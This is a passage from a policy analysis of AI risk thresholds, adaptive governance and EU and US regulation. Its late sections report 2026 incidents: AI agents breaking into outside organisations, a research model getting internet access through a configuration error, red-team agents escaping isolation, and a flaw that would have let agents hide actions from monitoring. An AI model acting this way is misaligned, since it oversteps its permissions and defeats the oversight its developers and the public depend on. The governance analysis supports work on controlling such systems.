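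Some critics think an estimate nobody has checked does more harm than no estimate. Their argument depends on four claims: that nobody can check the estimate before people use it, that people will trust it too much, that they will then make worse decisions than they would have without it, and that the error will persist.

Scenario totals, such as the annual loss from AI-assisted ransomware, are hard to check against what happens. The inputs are easier to check, because police can sometimes count criminal groups, insurers know what recovery costs, and researchers can run trials of single steps in an attack.

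There is good evidence that people trust such numbers too much. The summary of the Reactor Safety Study gave the public more confidence than the analysis justified, and journalists attached the wrong probability to Lloyd's $3.5 trillion scenario. Murray and colleagues warn readers not to base decisions on their exact figures, but people can easily quote the figures without the warning. Publishing a range helps only if the range is wide enough, and Lewis's group found that the ranges in the nuclear estimates were too narrow.

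The claim about worse decisions is the most important and the hardest to establish. People without an estimate still have to decide, and their decision implies one. A manager who refuses to pay for the better backups is acting as if the chance of a long closure were below 0.7%. If she never states this figure, her contractor cannot tell her it is too low. Similarly, a developer that releases a model without estimating the damage is acting as if the damage were acceptable.

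This reply is good but incomplete, because people without a number do not always guess. The manager might buy the backups as a precaution, but decide against it if an analyst mistakenly gave her an estimate of 0.14%. An estimate that is too low is especially dangerous when someone uses it to justify removing a safeguard. This is a concern for AI too. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop thought that many current methods may give only a lower bound on the risk, because they cover only some of the possible scenarios. A lower bound can support the claim that a model is too dangerous to release, but not the claim that it is safe.

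Errors are more likely to be corrected when modellers publish their work. Lewis's group could criticise the Reactor Safety Study in detail because Rasmussen's team had written down its assumptions, and readers of Murray and colleagues can see that one test task has two different ranks. If a company announces that its AI model adds $20 million a year to expected losses but keeps the calculation secret, outsiders can do little to correct the figure. The case against unchecked numbers is therefore strongest when a company offers a total as proof of safety without publishing the calculation, and weakest when defenders use published estimates to choose between safeguards.

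## From a tolerable level of harm to a capability limit

A scenario normally starts with a capability and ends with an estimate of harm. Developers and regulators can also work backwards. They choose how much harm they will tolerate, then look for the level of capability at which the estimated harm reaches that limit. This gives them a reason to set a capability threshold at that level.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes three steps for turning a risk threshold into a capability limit. First, someone sets the risk threshold, such as a limit on how far an AI system may raise the chance that cybercriminals cause a given amount of damage. Analysts then model how that damage could come about. Finally, they work out which capabilities would push the risk over the limit. The developer can then test each new model for those capabilities, which is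 much easier than estimating the damage from every release.

### One tolerance, three limits

In a hypothetical example, a regulator will tolerate a 1% chance per year that an AI model causes a cyberattack costing at least $1 billion. An attack counts only if it would not have happened without the model. Without this condition the limit would be useless, because attacks on that scale already happen. The attack on Jaguar Land Rover cost the equivalent of about $2.5 billion.

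Experts estimate the yearly chance for models at three levels of ability, which correspond to scores on a hacking test. They think the true figure has a 50% chance of being above the median and a 10% chance of being above the 90th percentile.

| Level | Test score | Median estimate | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 40 | 0.3% | 1% |
| Two | 60 | 0.8% | 4% |
| Three | 80 | 2% | 12% |

The median risk is within the tolerance at levels one and two but not at level three. If it grows by a constant percentage with each point on the test, it reaches 1% at a score of about 65. The 90th-percentile risk has already reached the tolerance at level one, so using it sets the limit at a score of 40.

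The regulator could also use the mean. Someone who thinks that a 0% chance and a 4% chance are equally plausible should act as if the chance were 2%. The experts' ranges extend further above the medians than below them, so the means are higher. If the ranges follow a lognormal curve, a common choice for such quantities, the means are about 0.5%, 1.8% and 5.3%, and the limit is a score of about 51.

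With the same tolerance and the same expert answers, the regulator could set the limit at 65, 51 or 40, depending on how it treats uncertainty. A developer whose model scores 60 could release it under the first limit but not under the other two.

The mean is the natural choice for a regulator who wants to keep the overall chance of such an attack below 1%, taking the experts' uncertainty into account. The median is harder to defend because it ignores how bad the upper half of the range is. If the 90th percentile at level two were 40% instead of 4%, the limit based on the median would stay the same. Using the 90th percentile makes sense for irreversible harm, but it would stop developers from going beyond level one, where the experts' median estimate is less than a third of the tolerance.

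Koessler and colleagues favour a larger margin of safety for more serious and less reversible harms. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), a memo from an expert meeting at the University of Oxford, similarly recommends safety buffers that match the likely measurement error and grow with the risk. A regulator can easily apply such caution twice. If it chose 1% instead of 3% because it distrusted the estimates, and then compares the 90th percentile with that 1%, it has allowed for the same uncertainty twice. It should therefore announce its rule for handling uncertainty along with the number.

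All three limits also assume that the experts considered every important scenario. Jackson and colleagues note that setting a threshold may require an upper bound. If the scenarios in this example cover only half the real risk, the true median at level two is 1.6%, and even the most permissive rule would put the limit below a score of 60.

### Safeguards as part of the limit

The estimates above describe a model without safeguards. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) links risk tolerance, model capability and safeguard strength, so that fixing any two determines the third. In the paper's fictional example, the developer of a model that solves 60% of the Cybench puzzles must protect the model to a stated security level to keep the chance of $500 million in damage below 1% a year.

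In the invented example, a developer must cut the risk to 1% before releasing a level-three model. Its safeguards must remove half the risk if it uses the median, 81% if it uses the mean, and 92% if it uses the 90th percentile. If the developer cannot achieve this reduction, Campos and colleagues want it to pause development.

Showing that safeguards remove 81% of the risk is much harder than requiring it. A model that refuses 81% of harmful requests does not meet the requirement, because criminals can keep trying. Caputo and colleagues describe two approaches a regulator can take. It can let developers choose any safeguards that lower the risk estimate far enough, which rewards those who find cheaper ones. It can instead prescribe particular safeguards, which may be better while nobody can measure their effects well.

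Developers' published policies are far from translating a tolerable level of harm into a capability limit. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores one company's policy 17% for turning its risk tolerance into measurable limits. The policy lists categories of benchmarks but doesn't name the tests or the scores that would count as high risk.

### Why the estimate should not decide alone

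Koessler and colleagues recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, but not to determine them. Their main reason is that estimates of AI risk are still far less reliable than tests of capability. The invented example supports their recommendation, since reasonable people could use the same answers to justify limits from 40 to 65.

They still want companies to set risk thresholds. If one team sets a threshold for hacking and another sets one for biology, the two may tolerate very different amounts of harm without anyone noticing. Stating both in deaths or dollars would expose the difference. Setting a limit in advance also makes it harder for a company to decide that a risk is acceptable after seeing the estimate.

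A fixed limit gives the company a reason to produce a low risk estimate. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking different assessors about different steps of a scenario, so that none of them can easily steer the overall estimate. Someone at the company could still lower it by choosing which scenarios to include.

Under their proposal, a company that exceeds a risk threshold might only have to inform its board or a regulator, or pay for more tests by outsiders, rather than face a ban. It could also keep a capability threshold that looks too permissive if the model has large benefits or there are good reasons to think the risk estimate is wrong. This exception is the weakest part of the proposal, because when estimates are so uncertain, a company can nearly always find a reason to distrust one it dislikes. Requiring the company to give that reason to a regulator would make the exception harder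 to abuse.

### Limits in other industries and in state law

Other industries have used numerical limits for decades, and Koessler and colleagues collected many of them. The table adds US regulators' benchmark for reactor core damage and the definitions of catastrophe in two state laws on AI.

| Source | What it limits or defines | States a probability? |
|---|---|---|
| US aviation | Failures that prevent safe flight and landing: 1 in a billion per flight hour | Yes |
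| US nuclear power | Damage to a reactor's core: 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year | Yes |
| UK nuclear power | Death of a member of the public: "unacceptable" above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year, "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million | Yes |
| Dutch nuclear power | An accident that kills 1,000 people: 1 in a billion per year | Yes |
| California's SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage | No |
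| New York's RAISE Act, with its 2026 amendments | Closely follows California's definition | No |

The nuclear and aviation figures are risk thresholds, because they limit how often something may happen. The two state laws only define a catastrophe. Jackson and colleagues describe California's law as covering risks that could plausibly contribute to such an event. If one developer put the chance at 0.01% a year and another at 5%, neither could tell from the dollar figure whether that was tolerable. The invented regulator uses the same $1 billion, which becomes a limit only when the 1% is added.

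The units can make a limit look stricter or weaker than it is. Campos and colleagues convert the aviation limit into one catastrophic failure in 114,155 plane-years, which assumes that a plane flies around the clock. A plane that flies ten hours a day would take about 274,000 years to reach a billion hours. But if the world's airliners together fly 100 million hours a year, failures at exactly the permitted rate would bring down a plane about once a decade. Similarly, a country with 100 reactors, each exactly at the American benchmark, has about a 1% chance of core damage each year. An AI model with hundreds of millions of users is more like a fleet than a single plane, so a 1% yearly limit is not necessarily as lax as it looks next to a limit of one in a billion per flight hour.

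Risk limits in other industries differ too much to settle what AI's limit should be. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues report acceptable probabilities ranging from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion per year, a 100,000-fold difference.

Some regulators are also much stricter about larger accidents. The Dutch limit is 1 in 100,000 per year for 10 deaths and 1 in 10 million for 100 deaths, so an accident ten times as deadly must be a hundred times as rare. If an AI limit followed the same rule and started at 1% for a $1 billion attack, it would cap the probability of a $100 billion attack at 1 in a million. Nobody can estimate AI risks that precisely, so for the worst harms a regulator would be comparing a very small limit with an estimate that could be wrong by a factor of thousands.

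Aviation regulators also use requirements that don't depend on probability. Touzet and colleagues give the example that a manufacturer must show a plane can still climb safely if an engine fails at the worst moment of take-off, however unlikely that failure is. Touzet and colleagues want similar guarantees against the most severe AI harms, whose probability they think must be zero. That goes further than the aviation test, which shows that a plane survives one specified failure but doesn't rule out others. They acknowledge that engineers cannot yet provide such proof for AI.

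### Two ways to find the limit

Murray and colleagues start with particular attacks and estimate the annual damage from each. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes starting with the threshold and building a Bayesian network of the conditions that determine whether a threat crosses it. It illustrates the approach with phishing. Murray and colleagues also use Bayesian networks, but each of theirs follows the steps of one attack, while a threshold network represents a wider system, including its defences.

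A small invented network shows how this works. Its two conditions are whether organised criminals have adopted a new model and whether most large firms have strong defences. If criminals have adopted the model, the yearly chance of a $1 billion attack is 0.3% with strong defences and 2% with weak ones. If they haven't, it is zero. The analyst thinks there is a 50% chance that criminals have adopted the model and a 60% chance that defences are strong:

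0.5 × (0.6 × 0.3% + 0.4 × 2%) = 0.49%

Then the police confirm that criminals are using the model, which raises the figure to 0.98%. A survey of firms lowers the estimated chance of strong defences to 50%, and the figure rises to 1.15%, above the tolerance. The model has not changed, so repeating a capability test would not have revealed the problem.

The workshop paper by Jackson and colleagues compares the two methods and finds that each has strengths the other lacks. Detailed attack scenarios help defenders find the step where a safeguard would help most. The threshold network can link a stated probability to a response such as an audit or a pause in deployment. But the number of probabilities it needs for an outcome doubles with each yes-or-no condition, so an outcome that depends on two conditions needs four probabilities and one that depends on ten needs 1,024. The arrows in a standard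 network also can't form a loop, so it can't directly show losses prompting better defences, which then discourage criminals.

The paper compares the methods' designs, not their results on the same threat, and developers of both methods helped write it. Its conclusion that regulators will probably need several models is still reasonable. If one method gives 0.6% and the other 0.8%, a regulator with a 1% tolerance can be somewhat more confident. If one gives 0.6% and the other 3%, the regulator should find the assumption causing the difference before relying on either. A regulator that uses both methods must still choose between the median, the mean and the 90th percentile.

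### Who should choose the tolerance

Koessler, Campos, Caputo and their colleagues think that governments, not AI companies, should choose the tolerance. The people who would suffer from an attack are mostly not the company's owners or customers, and a company under pressure from rivals has a reason to expose those people to more risk. At present, companies make the choice whenever they release a model. Until regulators act, Campos and colleagues want developers to publish their tolerance, consult the public and justify any large departure from the norms in other industries.

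Regulators outside AI have set tolerable levels of risk by looking at the risks people accept in daily life, copying other industries or weighing costs against benefits. In shipping, they used aviation figures to work out how much benefit should justify one expected death, and measured benefit by company revenue. This would work badly for AI, because the revenue from a model may be small compared with the value of a drug it helps find or the harm it helps criminals cause.

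The case against leaving the choice to companies is strong, but governments might not choose well either. A national regulator answers to people who may receive most of the economic benefit, while an attack can happen in any country. Jackson and colleagues' workshop participants considered an international body modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which combines the work of many independent research groups. They noted that governments have pressed that panel towards cautious conclusions, and that AI companies and their home countries would have similar motives.

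Choosing the tolerance is also separate from estimating the risk. Developers know most about their models, while governments have better information about criminals and hostile states. Some workshop participants wanted developers to produce the first estimates and outsiders to check them. An organisation that sells services to a developer should not later audit that developer's work.

### Several models under one limit

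Several models can each stay below the tolerance but together exceed it. Suppose five developers each release a model with a 0.8% yearly chance of causing a $1 billion attack. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one such attack in a year is 3.9% (1 − 0.992⁵). Risk also accumulates over time, so even if the combined yearly chance stayed at 1%, the chance of at least one such attack over ten years would be 9.6%.

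The true total could be lower than 3.9%. If the same criminals would use whichever model was easiest to get, five similar models might be little more dangerous than one. The total could also be higher, because criminals might use one model to find flaws and another to deceive staff, in attacks that neither model makes possible alone.

A limit on the risk each model adds does not by itself limit the total risk. If five models arrive one after another and each adds 0.4 percentage points, every developer passes a test that allows one point, but the total still rises by two. Koessler and colleagues also warn that if developers count their competitors' expected models as part of the baseline, each could justify a reckless release on the grounds that others will be reckless anyway.

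Campos and colleagues define the tolerance as the total risk that society accepts from AI systems and compare it to a budget. Dividing the 1% equally would give each of the five developers about 0.2%. In the invented example, the median estimate for even a level-one model exceeds that share. A regulator would also have to decide how much to leave for a sixth developer.

American regulators faced a smaller version of this problem with rocket launches. They once had a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of debris, toxic gas and blast, and replaced these with one limit of 100 in a million for all three. A launch with almost no toxic risk could then carry a little more risk from debris. A shared limit for AI could give developers the same flexibility, but only if someone could add up their risks. Developers would have to report estimates for the same kind of event, over the same period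 and with the same treatment of uncertainty. If one developer reported a median and another a 90th percentile, the regulator could not add the two figures.

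## Revising rules as AI systems change

A limit on an AI model depends on estimates of what attackers can do with it and how well firms can defend themselves. Both can change within months. In the invented network for a $1 billion attack, new information about criminals and defences raised the estimated risk above the regulator's tolerance, although the AI model stayed the same. Regulators therefore need a way to notice when a limit no longer fits, and a way to change it.

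*Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance* (Reuel and Undheim, 2024) uses the term "adaptive governance" for an arrangement in which AI and its rules develop together, rather than one in which lawmakers write rigid rules once. Such an arrangement needs four parts: a rule, an observation that triggers a review, a response prepared in advance, and someone with authority to act.

The wholesaler with forty employees could manage its software updates this way. The rule is that the contractor installs updates every Sunday. The trigger is a notice from the software's maker that criminals are exploiting a flaw in the ordering page. The prepared response is a rehearsed procedure for taking the page offline and accepting orders by telephone until the flaw is fixed. The contractor has authority to start it without asking the manager, who may be on holiday. Having to reach the manager first may give the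 criminals an extra weekend to exploit the flaw. If nobody reads the maker's notices, the contractor may not learn about the flaw until the criminals demand a ransom.

Flexibility alone is a weak commitment. If a firm's policy is to update its software "as circumstances require", its contractor can do almost anything without breaking it. The OECD's *How anticipatory governance can lead to AI policies* lists "agile regulation" among five elements of good governance, but a regulator could agree with all five and still not know when to restrict a model. The World Economic Forum (2026) recommends safeguards that adapt to a system's behaviour, such as dynamic content filters. These adjust automatically, but they don't require anyone to reconsider whether the model should be on sale.

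### Choosing a policy for many futures

A regulator may also have to choose its first policy while experts disagree about what will happen. Robust decision making is a method for finding a policy that does tolerably well across many futures, even if it is not the best in any of them. Researchers at RAND developed it and have used it to plan water supplies in a changing climate.

Suppose a regulator must decide how a developer may release a model that finds software flaws as well as top specialists do. The analysis has five steps:

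1. List the policies, the uncertainties and the measure of success. The developer could release the model to everyone at once, give defenders a 90-day head start, or restrict it to vetted users. The regulator doesn't know whether firms will install fixes quickly, or whether a rival will soon publish a similar model that anyone can download. It measures success by total cost, which includes losses from attacks and the benefits people miss if they can't use the model.
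2. Calculate the cost of each policy in each future. A real study might use thousands of futures, but this one has four.
3. Calculate each policy's regret, which is how much more it costs than the best policy for that future.
4. Find the futures in which the most promising policy still does badly.
5. Improve the policy and repeat the calculation.

The table gives invented costs in billions of dollars, with the regret in brackets.

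| Future | Open release | Head start for defenders | Vetted users only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick fixes, no rival model | 2 (0) | 3 (1) | 6 (4) |
| Slow fixes, no rival model | 12 (6) | 7 (1) | 6 (0) |
| Quick fixes, rival model | 3 (0) | 4 (1) | 9 (6) |
| Slow fixes, rival model | 13 (0) | 14 (1) | 17 (4) |

The head start is never the cheapest policy, but it never costs over $1 billion more than the cheapest, while each of the others can cost $6 billion more. The head start still does badly when firms are slow and a rival model appears, so the regulator might add a programme that helps small firms install fixes. If the programme costs $1 billion and prevents $4 billion in losses whenever firms would otherwise be slow, the worst case falls from $14 billion to $11 billion.

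The experts can start without agreeing on probabilities. Compared with the original head start, open release saves $1 billion in three of the futures and costs $5 billion more in the one with slow fixes and no rival model, so it is cheaper on average only if that future has a probability below one in six. An expert who puts that probability at 30% and one who puts it at 70% can both support the head start.

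The choice of futures can still decide the result. If an analyst adds a future in which the head start is a disaster, the head start can look worse than the alternatives, however improbable that future is. Leaving out attacks that AI agents launch without being told to may make every policy look better than it is.

### Deciding in advance when to switch

Dynamic adaptive policy pathways, a method that Dutch researchers developed for water management, helps planners decide how long a policy will work and what should replace it. Suppose the regulator has chosen the head start for defenders:

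1. Find the point at which the policy fails. Analysts conclude that 90 days will be too short once a widely available model can complete, half the time, hacking tasks that take an expert 32 hours.
2. List the possible replacements and the point at which each would fail. Restricting new models to vetted users might work until they can complete 200-hour tasks. After that, the regulator would stop new releases until defences improved.
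3. Map the possible routes. A developer can restrict its next model but cannot recall one that thousands of people have downloaded. The regulator therefore forbids developers to publish the weights of these models, which keeps the later options open.
4. Set the trigger early enough. Vetting users and obtaining the legal powers will take eight months. The best model can now complete four-hour tasks, and this length doubles every four months, so it will reach 32 hours in a year. Preparations must begin in four months, when the model reaches eight hours.
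5. Keep measuring. An official checks the figure every month and starts the preparations when it reaches eight hours.

The trigger is well below the point of failure because the response takes time. If the policy fails at a task length *L*, the response takes a time *T* to prepare, and the length doubles every *D*, then:

trigger = L / 2^(T/D)

Here that gives 32 / 2^(8/4), or eight hours.

AI companies' if-then commitments are simpler than pathways. Outsiders can check a commitment fairly easily if the company clearly defines both the capability and the safeguards it will introduce in response. But the commitment may not include a trigger for starting preparations, or a next step if the safeguards stop working. It also normally depends only on the model's capability, whereas a pathway can include triggers based on slow software updates or a rise in break-ins.

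Robust decision making is a way to compare policies, so it doesn't bind anyone. A regulator could use it to choose the first policy, use pathways to decide when to prepare the next one, and turn the result into if-then rules that companies have to follow.

### What the European code requires

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. Companies can comply by signing the voluntary code of practice. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that signatories have less administrative work and more legal certainty than companies that prove compliance in another way. The table summarises the duties most relevant to scenarios and revision, using the text on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page.

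| Measure | What a signatory must do |
|---|---|
| 1.1 | Set trigger points for lighter tests, and estimate when it will have a model above the highest risk tier its models have reached |
| 1.2 | Run these tests throughout the model's life, and complete a full risk assessment before putting it on the market |
| 1.3 | Reassess its safety framework every 12 months, or sooner if it has reason to think the framework is inadequate |
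| 2.2 | Write "appropriate" scenarios for each systemic risk |
| 3.3 | Model each risk with state-of-the-art methods, building on the scenarios |
| 3.4 | Estimate the probability and severity of harm, in numbers or in words |
| 4.1 | Define measurable risk tiers, including one that the model has not reached, and add a safety margin |
| 4.2 | Proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable |
| 7.2 | Explain why the risks are acceptable, and state the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would fail |
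| 7.6 | Update its report on the model if one of those conditions occurs, and normally every six months for its most capable models |

Measures 7.2 and 7.6 together create a trigger for updating a company's report on a model. The company might write in the report that its case for releasing the model depends on its filters stopping at least 95% of known jailbreaks. If a new jailbreak works 20% of the time, the company has to update the report. If the risks are no longer acceptable, Measure 4.2 requires the company to act before proceeding, for example by adding safeguards, restricting the model or withdrawing it.

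The forecasts in Measure 1.1 provide the information needed to set a trigger early under the pathway method. They can be ranges or probability distributions, and companies may draw on joint surveys and forecasts to make them.

The code's requirements for scenarios are much looser. A signatory chooses how many to write and how detailed to make them, and it can describe the resulting risk as "moderate" without giving a figure in money or deaths. It must define its risk tiers by capability and may add risk estimates. It can therefore comply fully with the code while relying mainly on capability thresholds.

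### Enforcement since August 2026

On 2 August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. It can now evaluate models and restrict access to them, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission's AI Office began by requesting information from companies. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Some requests concerned security, outside evaluation and monitoring models after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries of their training data.

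Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. The Commission sent both companies more questions on 6 November. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said the companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, adds that the Commission asked the companies how they had changed their risk assessments and asked about reports that new models are harder to monitor.

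The companies' replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies. It had not fined either company.

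Virkkunen also said that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. This is a problem for the code's reporting deadlines, which include two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. Each deadline is counted from when the company becomes aware that its model was involved, so a company that monitors its agents badly may be allowed to report an incident later.

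The companies may also dispute whether the law covers these incidents, because the AI Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that specialists doubt the Act applies. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, however, quotes a Commission official who says the Act does not apply during testing but does once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. This reading makes sense as safety policy, because a break-in does the same damage whether or not the model was on sale. The code also calls for companies to assess risks during development, but it is voluntary and cannot extend the Act, so the question could end up in court.

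### Duties in California and Illinois

California's SB 53 relies more on publication. Large developers must publish a safety framework, review it at least once a year, and publish any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days. They must also send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. European law is less clear about such models.

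California's law requires developers to disclose how much they used outside evaluators, but it does not require an independent audit. Illinois adds an audit requirement. An audit can show whether a company followed its own framework, but it is less useful if the framework is so vague that almost any conduct would comply.

### What prompted the decisions of 2026

Four decisions by AI companies in 2026 show what has led them to change their rules or stop work.

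| Decision | Main prompt |
|---|---|
| Anthropic drops its pledge to pause, February | Competition |
| OpenAI pauses some training, August | An incident and a capability threshold |
| OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models, September | An incident |
| OpenAI holds back GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Tests of the model's behaviour |

Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but version 3.0 of its policy removed that promise. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The argument for this change relies on a scenario in which a careful developer stops, less careful ones continue, and the world is no safer. That is plausible, but Anthropic already had competitors when it made the promise. To count as adaptation,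 the change needs evidence that competition had since changed in a way that made the promise harmful or useless.

After the July break-in at Hugging Face and the finding that Astra might have reached the Critical level, OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) for two weeks in August and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. It also began rewriting its framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. The Critical threshold helped OpenAI act before Astra's release, but it had not prevented the break-in, which involved more than one of the company's models.

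OpenAI paused frontier model training in September after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. It resumed training on 1 October, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and configuration mistakes that let them reach the internet, move between systems and communicate across barriers meant to isolate them. OpenAI repaired these weaknesses and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. The incident also led to a new rule. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, says the company now considers it responsible to train its most advanced models without live internet access.

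GPT-6.1 Astra was different because the concern arose in tests before its release. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model did not reliably stay within its permissions. A test for this resembles a threshold, but it concerns what a model tends to do rather than how capable it is. A less capable model could fail the same test, so an if-then commitment tied only to capability could miss the problem. OpenAI says it holds models back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards, and that every model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use and from there to the public.

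On 29 October, OpenAI also revised its published guidelines for how its models should behave. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that the new version makes faithfulness to human intent the foundation, so that models consider what people mean and don't follow instructions too literally. OpenAI acknowledged that its current models do not fully reflect the guidelines. Revising the guidelines is therefore only part of the response, and the tests that held back GPT-6.1 Astra are better evidence of whether a model follows them.

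In the public accounts of these four decisions, no company stopped or changed a rule because an estimated annual loss had passed a limit. Scenarios may have influenced the decisions earlier, since companies can use them to choose thresholds and tests. But there is no evidence yet that quantified scenarios can make a developer stop when tests and incidents do not.

### When the response takes too long

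Critics of triggers worry that AI will improve faster than anyone can respond. In the pathway example, the regulator had four months before it had to start preparing. If the length of task a model can complete doubled every two months instead of every four, the model would reach the 32-hour limit in six months, but the new restrictions would still take eight months. The formula would put the trigger at two hours, a level the model has already passed.

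The European response to the summer's incidents shows that such delays are realistic. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack in July, and the Commission was still preparing formal proceedings in December. A company that controls its own computers can stop training within days. The comparison is unfair to regulators, who have to collect evidence and respect the other side's rights, but it shows why a formal investigation cannot be the only response.

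If the regulator vets likely users and obtains its legal powers now, the final switch might take two months instead of eight. The trigger could then be 16 hours, even with capability doubling every two months. But the regulator may make preparations it never needs. That risk is reasonable for a measure it can easily reverse, such as a list of vetted users, but harder to justify for a long halt to development.

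Scheduled reviews can catch changes that no trigger covers. The chairs who led the drafting of the European code's safety chapter recommend reviewing it regularly, such as every two years, with emergency changes only in very rare cases. This would make the rules predictable, but if capability doubles every four months, it grows 64-fold in two years. Reviewing every two years may suit the code's general duties, but companies need to check particular limits much more often.

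Someone also has to track changes in AI between reviews. The chairs warned in 2025 that nobody at the AI Office was assigned to follow frontier developments and work out what they meant for its enforcement, and they proposed a special unit. Jackson and colleagues similarly call for institutions that can maintain and update risk models. Without such people, a policy can include a trigger while nobody measures whether AI has reached it.

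### When the company can weaken its own rule

Another danger is that a company under competitive pressure can describe any retreat from its rules as adaptation, as Anthropic's decision in February illustrates. Companies should still be allowed to loosen a rule, because a limit can turn out to be stricter than necessary. For example, defenders might no longer need a 90-day head start if most firms began installing fixes within a day.

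One remedy is to make limits harder to loosen than to tighten. For example, a company could be allowed to introduce a stricter limit immediately but required to wait three months before relaxing one, while outsiders examine its evidence. The European code only requires a log explaining how and why each version of a framework changed. The log makes a weaker rule easier to notice but doesn't stop the company from adopting it.

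Outside evaluators can supply evidence that a company does not control. Measure 3.5 of the code normally requires companies to give independent evaluators free access to their most capable models on the market, including versions with the fewest safeguards. Companies generally cannot delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. This makes it harder for a company to loosen a rule based on selected test results.

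METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reviewed OpenAI's internal systems and found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them that it had since fixed all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Unless evaluators can return to check the repairs, the public has to rely on the company's word.

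In an open letter to European leaders, summarised by Uuk, three campaign groups similarly argue that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and that the EU should be able to check claims about computing power and test results. Touzet and colleagues describe an arrangement that would move more of the decision outside the company. Developers would model the risks, independent experts would audit those risk models, and regulators would compare the results with limits set in advance.

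### Why fixed rules are easier to enforce

An advantage of fixed rules is that a regulator can prove that a company exceeded a number more easily than that its scenarios were not "appropriate". The AI Act, for example, presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations, which a regulator can check from records of computing power.

The threshold can become a poor guide to danger as more models pass it. The code's chairs assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow the rules for systemic risk, but they cite estimates that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years. The AI Office would then have to spread its staff across many models that are no longer among the most advanced. The Commission can update the threshold, but someone still has to decide when it has stopped working.

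Regulators can get much of the benefit of both approaches by fixing the procedure and letting the limits change. The law can set the date of each review, the deadline for reporting incidents, who must decide, and what happens if nobody does. For example, permission to sell a model might expire after six months unless an independent evaluator confirms that the model remains below the current trigger. The regulator would only have to check whether the company had a valid certificate, and the company would have a strong reason to get the evaluation done on time. The main drawback is that a shortage of evaluators could take safe models off the market, so the regulator would have to build enough testing capacity before the first certificates expired.
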